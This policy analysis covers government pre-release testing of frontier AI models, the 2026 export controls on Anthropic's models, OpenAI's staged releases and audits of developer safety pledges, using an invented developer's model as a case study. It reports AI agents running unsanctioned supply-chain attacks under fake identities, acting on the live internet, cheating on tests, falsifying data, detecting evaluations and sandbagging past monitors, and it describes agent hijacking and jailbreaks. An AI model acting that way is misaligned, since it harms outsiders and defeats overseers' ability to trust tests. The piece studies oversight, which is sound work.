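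Testers also have secrets to protect. A government chemist who types a question based on classified weapons research into Alder's interface reveals it to anyone at Alder who can read the logs. This gives the government a reason to run classified tests of Heron inside its own building, which usually means Alder must hand over the weights. The secure storage and access logs that Axios reported in the August framework make the most sense if the government holds its own copy. Sealed hardware known as a secure enclave could in principle let the chemist test Heron without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

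US law offers developers some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from release. These laws would deter an official from sending Heron's design to a newspaper, but they are less help against a tester who leaves for a rival laboratory and remembers which training method worked. A waiting period before such moves would reduce the problem but make it harder for CAISI to hire.

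The government might also exploit the model, and the NSA has reason to keep quiet about useful flaws the model finds in other companies' software. Access logs can expose a rogue employee, but they won't stop an agency's leaders from using a flaw for spying. Before handing over a copy, Alder could ask for written terms requiring officials to use it only for evaluation, report flaws in other companies' software to the makers by a fixed date, and delete the copy afterwards. The June order's intellectual property protections might cover the limit on use, but probably not the duty to report flaws.

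Testing at a civilian office such as CAISI reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. According to NIST, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations. Findings may therefore reach people well outside the testing team.

### What government tests have found

The published results are a small and probably flattering sample of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. Companies wrote several of the accounts themselves, mostly about problems they had already fixed.

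In one of these cases, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a user's behalf. In July 2025 the testers found two new software vulnerabilities. At first they thought other protections would keep attackers from using either one. Then they combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

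This is good evidence for government testing but weaker evidence for testing before release. Although CAISI had used its early access to learn how the product worked, it attacked the released version, so the vulnerabilities had apparently already reached customers.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse earlier in the product cycle, in May 2025, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and they set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded. Anthropic made deeper changes to its safeguards. After government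 testers found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works for many forbidden requests, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

None of this made the systems secure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* drew on two years of testing and found that testers could still bypass every system in some way.

Government testers can also compare rival companies' models on the same test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Officials who thought in April 2026 that only Anthropic had a model this capable would have had to revise their plans within weeks.

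In the most revealing published test of a single model, UK AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders to finish a hacking exercise, for example through a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target relies on. The exercise was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The network was fake, and other language models made up the response to each of Astra's commands.

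Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some runs, Astra invented identities and first made useful contributions to a software project so that its developers would trust the malicious code that followed. It often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

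A few extra words in the instructions therefore removed most of the problem, and any customer can add them. The results are more troubling when compared with OpenAI's. In a similar OpenAI test, which included a planted system that was off limits, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 59.6% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol. UK AISI found in its own test that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the tests differ, but officials who had only OpenAI's documents would have missed the more worrying one.

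UK AISI had good reason to fake the network. From 25 to 28 July 2026, during its hacking tests, AI agents acted against real people and organizations. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of a real software project. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no harm. OpenAI explained that the testers had turned on internet access so the agents could download tools, switched off the model's hacking filters to measure its underlying ability, and never told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. UK AISI has since tightened its security. Before giving anyone a version of Heron without safeguards, Alder should ask what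 network the testers plan to run it on.

### Why a short test can miss dangers

Charnock and colleagues say that three weeks or less is usually too short for testers to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. For Heron, a full 30-day window under the June order would contain 21 working days, just enough to meet the European figure. If Alder delivers Heron on 3 September, the testers get nine working days before the hospitals receive it.

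With so little time, testers tend to reuse old tests, and a new model may have been hardened against them. CAISI saw this with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. NIST wrote that the success rate "increased dramatically" when the testers developed attacks specifically for the new model.

Testers may also stop each run too early. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a widely used web browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. Alder, which stopped every run after 24 hours, would have recorded that attempt as a failure.

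Detecting rare behavior requires many runs. If Astra attacks outsiders in 0.4% of runs, a tester who does only 100 runs has a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of seeing no attack. Scores can also mislead because models cheat. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking exercises, and all five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts to tell whether a score reflects hacking skill or another route to the answer.

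Models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and this is the problem that more testing time would help least. Apollo Research, a private organization, had three days to test Astra for deception. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. In one task it falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to treat low rates like this as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, since the testing was short and Astra might have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

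A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that the test environment is fake. Astra often considered that UK AISI's network might be fake, and it may have attacked only because it thought no real people were involved, which would make the 12% less alarming. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then took forbidden actions, so a model's belief that nobody can get hurt is not very reassuring.

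More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment and found that it could still identify the institute by name. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, because testers can count how often it mentions a test, but this method may stop working. OpenAI found that Astra could follow instructions about how to word its reasoning 60.9% of the time in passages of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, it could do so without alerting monitors built to catch that. If models keep gaining control over their reasoning, testers will need to examine their internal activity, which is the kind of access developers have been slowest to give.

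## Deciding what happens after the tests

Alder, the invented developer, still decides when to release Heron after government testers have finished with it. The June 2026 order lets officials examine a model but gives them no power to hold it back. Suppose the testers tell Alder on 14 September about the eleven flaws in the patient-records program and the weak refusal, three days before ten hospital networks are due to receive the model. Any of these could follow:

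- Alder changes nothing and keeps to its dates. Officials can still warn the maker of the records program.
- Alder trains Heron not to believe everyone who claims to be a hospital administrator, and the testers check the repair.
- The hospital networks get Heron on 17 September, but Alder postpones the public release until they have patched their systems.
- Alder keeps Heron from everyone outside the company for a few more weeks.
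- Officials restrict Heron under some other law, whatever Alder wants.

Anthropic and OpenAI went through most of this list in June and July 2026, before the review framework was ready.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, the closed network that had received Mythos Preview in April. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), American officials, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped its staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

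Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

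Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It later tested this claim against Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration attack, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could launch anything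 new. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders reached it too. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the action. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

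The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. It complained that the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

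That account appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later, improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The accounts could both be true if CAISI ran those tests after 12 June, or if officials feared what even a rare bypass of the safeguards might release. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation Kessler described.

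### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, not on the order President Trump had signed ten days earlier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to inform a particular company that it needs a licence, when an item might otherwise reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

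Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented. Such a broad letter also fits badly with a regulation about named countries.

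More fundamentally, letting someone type a question into Fable 5 may not be an export. The weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls, and the customer gets only an answer. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

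Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that works, access does leak the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations let companies share finished software with foreigners inside the United States even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the government on the facts, accepting that a model with such hacking abilities could be useful to foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

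The procedure was as weak as the legal theory. Kessler said the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had bypassed a notice process required by the 2018 act. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily before the order arrived. The answer matters to any developer thinking of joining a scheme, because a private warning is much easier to handle than a legal order.

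Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Allowing Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted any safeguard.

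On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is more specific about what comes next. When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards before broad release. It will set aside computing power for the testers, and its engineers will work alongside them. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks.

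Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane pointed out. The exact terms of the commitments are undisclosed, so it is unclear whether handing over the next model late would count as a breach. If it would, Anthropic is the only American developer known to risk legal consequences for breaking a promise of early access.

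Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic has since started drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others could discover it.

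By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these. Heron's weak refusal would score high on all four, because Heron finds flaws that earlier models miss, and the trick presumably works for any program, takes one sentence, and requires no expertise to think of. A shared scale wouldn't determine whether Alder should postpone the release, but Alder and the testers could use it to agree on how serious a finding is without inventing a standard in the last week.

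### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been talking to officials about GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

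OpenAI had rated the model below its "Critical" level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the flagship version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI favoured a phased release because of Sol's increased abilities, but said the government had requested the small, government-vetted preview.

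The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's account of how they got access varied with the audience. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and officials gave feedback. This process was approval rather than notice if OpenAI had to wait for officials to agree to a name. The memo is probably the better guide to how the process felt inside the company, since its readers had to explain the delay to customers.

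CAISI kept testing during the preview, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, but he did not say what they were (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Any repairs made during the 13 days may have been important or only cosmetic.

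A White House official rejected the whole description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is correct about the June order but hard to believe about the previous two weeks, because OpenAI itself had said, according to Smillie, that it received a green light from the government's leadership.

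### Choosing the trusted partners

Before June, developers picked their own early users. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). By the end of June, officials were vetting both leading companies' lists of early users.

Commerce's list for Mythos 5 had legal force, while OpenAI's list was based on a request. Organisations not on Commerce's list could not use Mythos 5 unless Anthropic obtained a licence, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

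Officials have published no criteria for clearing a partner and no way to appeal. Representative Trahan objected that political appointees were "deciding who's in and who's out". With Heron, a bad choice could give early access to only one of two companies that make patient-records software. The other company's hospitals would then stay exposed for longer, and the company might lose some of them as customers.

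Foreign organisations are in the weakest position. The 26 June approval restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still asking to restore access for its other partners in the US and abroad. The next version, Mythos 5.1, also started with American organisations only, according to tbreak. But attackers can exploit the same software flaws in other countries. Although a short list reduces the chance of a leak, defenders left off it gain nothing from the delay except whatever patches the chosen partners produce.

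### Launches after the framework

The companies that met White House staff on 4 August agreed to the new framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The September launches went more smoothly than those in June. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The June release was divided the same way, but this time no shutdown followed three days later.

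GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a government review followed by release. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model, and he called the review productive. He said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026)). On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak security program, with paying customers to follow within days.

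Officials may have asked for nothing because OpenAI had already restricted Astra on its own. The company slowed the release in August because of Astra's hacking abilities, and the versions it launched blocked the most advanced of them. The framework may also have helped, and Altman had predicted in July that the next review would be much smoother. OpenAI is the only source for what officials asked.

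Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had itself withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1. The government's part in later launches is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, but a system card is the developer's account of its own model and does not have to record what officials requested or what the developer refused.

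### When a request has a threat behind it

The government's actions in these cases had quite different legal footings:

| Government action | Legal footing | Penalty for refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Voluntary cooperation | None in law |
| Licence requirement of 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Civil or criminal |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None stated; the order's framework was unfinished | None in law |
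| Review of Astra | The order's voluntary framework | None in law |

OpenAI was therefore formally free to refuse. It described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and it had begun working with officials before Anthropic received the letter. It also had its own reason to agree, because it thought a short preview was the quickest way to a broad release. Developers can also choose to limit a release at first without being threatened. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners in April, when there was no order or framework.

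But the request reached OpenAI while its main rival's best models were offline by government order, and everyone involved knew it. Kessler later almost stated the connection outright. According to S&P Global, a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers now knew it might use them on anyone who bypassed the order's voluntary process. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has described an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Tech Brew reported that Meta had also faced pressure to submit its models for review.

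Government contracts are another possible source of pressure. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the two failed to agree on limits to military use of the company's models. The dispute showed how far the government would go against a supplier, though it was not about notice or testing. OpenAI has a lot of government business to lose. More than a million government employees already have ChatGPT, and an expanded agreement makes about 23 million public-sector workers eligible, according to OpenAI. Neither Axios nor Roytburg and Nolan reported any threat to those contracts over GPT-5.6, so this part of the case is conjecture.

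The events of June and July look more like coercion than voluntary cooperation. Commerce's doubtful legal position weakens this interpretation only slightly, because a developer would lose customers long before a court ruled in its favor. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, and any developer would prefer a two-week preview to that. Voluntary cooperation is more plausible for Astra, because OpenAI had announced a delay before the review and apparently made no concessions.

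Export control is also an imprecise way to put pressure on a developer. Officials have to justify it by the risk of foreign access, and it cut off American users in June only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. A developer that sold only to verified Americans could have kept serving them. Using export control also took a defensive tool away from allied countries. Officials would probably hesitate to do that again over a minor disagreement about a test result, so a company like Alder has some room to refuse.

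Alder could ask officials to put any request to limit Heron in writing and to name the law they would rely on if it refused. That would show how much freedom Alder has to refuse. If officials name no law, Alder can weigh the request on its merits. If they cite the Export Control Reform Act, Alder's lawyers can start work before the hospitals are due to receive Heron.

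## Scoring developers against their public promises

Although developers and officials settle most questions about an unreleased model in private, anyone can compare the developers' public promises with what the companies publish about their own conduct. In 2025, Wang and colleagues made the most thorough such comparison, scoring all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

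### Turning a promise into a question

The eight commitments are too loose for anyone to mark them simply as kept or broken. Wang and colleagues therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words copied from the text. An auditor could use roughly the same procedure for any other pledge:

1. Copy the exact words of a promise and turn them into a question with a yes or no answer.
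2. Decide what evidence would earn a yes.
3. Choose a cut-off date and collect the company's own documents up to that date, such as blog posts, system cards and policies.
4. Have two people score every question separately, each recording a source and a quotation.
5. Discuss the disagreements, then publish every score with the reason for it.

The second step matters most for government notice. The 2023 text includes a commitment to work toward sharing information with governments, and Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if it shared something not already public. Selling software to an agency, testifying to Congress or joining the government's large AI safety consortium did not count. Meta maintained that it had met the commitment by publishing details of its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers credited that under public reporting instead.

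Alder, the invented company with the flaw-finding model Heron, would score zero on this indicator because neither it nor the agency published anything about the notice or the tests. A rival that announced a testing agreement but never gave the agency a model would probably pass.

### The results

The study scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using evidence published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

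The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, with an average of 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%.

The four indicators for information sharing had very different results:

| Indicator | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Belongs to a forum for developing safety standards | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
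| Shares information with government | 2 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the last one (12.5%), because of their August 2024 testing agreements. The pattern follows the wording of the pledge quite closely, since joining a forum was its only firm obligation.

According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, reporting for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. Her results were similar, with evidence of red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing.

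### How far to trust the scores

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial, but chance would produce a good part of it. If each scorer had awarded points at random 53% of the time, they would still have agreed on about half the judgements (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that removes this effect. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

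(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

This is a rough calculation from the study's totals, not the researchers' own figure, and it assumes that both scorers awarded points at the final average rate. By a common rule of thumb, 0.51 is "moderate".

The scorers disagreed on 117 judgements, about seven per company, and the whole team settled each one by discussion. They also refined their criteria during scoring as disagreements came up. The order of the top four means very little, since only one point separates OpenAI from Anthropic and three separate OpenAI from Microsoft. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large for these disagreements to explain.

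The ranking also depends on how the points are weighted. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for finding weaknesses have two, so public reporting counts for more in the total. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google. Anthropic received four points by default for labelling AI-generated sound and images, because it makes no models that produce them. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

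The paper gives Palantir two different scores for protecting its model weights. In the text, Palantir scores zero and the average for that commitment is 17%, while in the tables it gets full marks and the average is 23%. The overall mean of 53.3% matches the tables. The discrepancy does not affect the indicator on government.

A more basic limit is that a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Adobe, for example, said it red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got a zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence of it. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves.

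The study also can't show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Every company passed the indicator on reporting what its models can do, which a company would do anyway to sell its models.

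The dates suggest that the 2023 pledge had a fairly small effect on government access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their testing agreements 13 months after making the pledge. Google and Microsoft took almost three years, and signed a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. xAI, which never made the pledge, signed at the same time as Google and Microsoft. Alarm about hacking and pressure from the government explain this timing better than the pledge does, although the pledge may have made the first two agreements easier to negotiate.

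### The government indicator in 2026

Google and Microsoft would earn the point they failed to get in 2024 because of the agreements that NIST announced in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep theirs under their renegotiated agreements, so at least four of the 16 signatories (25%) pass. Google arguably passed already in December 2025, when it signed its memorandum with Britain, because the commitment refers to governments in general.

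Meta came closest to being the fifth. On 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. It is unclear whether Meta has since signed.

The other eleven are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. None of them is among the five developers with announced agreements. A zero is not concerning for most of these companies, because they don't build models near the frontier and have little to notify the government about. Amazon's lack of an announced agreement matters more, because it trains its own large models, the Nova family.

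Four is a minimum because some companies may share models with officials without announcing it. Some may do so under the August 2026 framework, for example, whose participants the White House has not listed. CAISI's public reports are also reportedly paused, so a scorer who requires public evidence could find less of it in 2027 than in 2024, even if officials see many more models before release.

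### Scoring the safety frameworks

An auditor can also examine the promises in companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

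These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. However, a company that copied the best practice in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%. Even Anthropic could therefore gain 20 points by adopting what its competitors had already put in writing.

Only one of the 65 criteria concerns sharing information with governments, so a framework's total score is very weak evidence of whether the company promises to give them notice. A more useful finding, from Stelling and colleagues, is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor can check almost nothing against such wording.

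Some companies have weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. If the March version of Alder's framework promises notice 30 days before release and the August version promises "timely" notice, an auditor who reads only the August version won't see that the promise was weakened. Auditors should save a dated copy of every version.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral, and xAI failed.

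The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which can reveal facts that aren't in any published document. The institute asked whether each company has a formal written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for acceptable risk, even if the company won't release the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy. It also said that outside testers finished their work on its latest model only after many teams inside the company were already using it.

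However, questionnaires depend on companies' willingness to answer, and only five of the nine replied. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

The grades are harder to check than the scores in the 2025 study. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often the experts agreed. The grade for information sharing also combines ten indicators, only one of which covers reporting incidents and notifying governments, so Anthropic's B+ in that category doesn't separately measure how well it notifies governments. Two of the other indicators are whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban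 on superintelligence.

### Where the audits agree and clash

All three audits put Anthropic at or near the top. They also agree that companies make vague promises and that outsiders can verify very little of what happens inside. They clash over government notice, because they count different things as evidence:

| Company | Agreement to let CAISI test models | Policy on notifying governments, according to the Future of Life Institute |
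| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Procedures for reporting serious incidents within legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | No written requirement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety |
| xAI | May 2026 | No information found |
| Meta | None by 24 June 2026 | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |

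OpenAI passes Wang and colleagues' test but fails the questionnaire's. Both results can be correct, because a testing agreement lets officials examine the models a company submits, while a written policy would require the company to report a dangerous model it had planned to keep to itself. Whether a company has a written policy does not reliably predict its conduct, though. OpenAI voluntarily contacted the White House about Astra two months after the index's cut-off.

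The result for xAI is harder to defend. NIST announced xAI's agreement four weeks before the cut-off, yet the index records no information about xAI's commitments to notify governments. The indicator mainly covers incidents and dangerous findings, which may explain the omission. But its definition names CAISI as a possible recipient and lists information-sharing agreements as evidence, so the index probably should have mentioned the agreement.

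The audits can also move in opposite directions over time. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition of the index in December 2025, when xAI had a D and OpenAI a C+. By the following summer, xAI had fallen to an F and OpenAI to a C. Over the same months, the number of developers with American testing agreements rose from two to five.

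The experts thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Pause promises may have eroded, but government access expanded. A general safety grade is therefore a poor substitute for counting the companies that give notice.

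### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from their results. A commitment should state a specific goal and what would count as meeting it. It should also fit the company's role, because a promise to protect model weights means little from a firm that hardly develops models. And companies should have to show the public what they did, for instance in a report six months after signing. They cite as a good example a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

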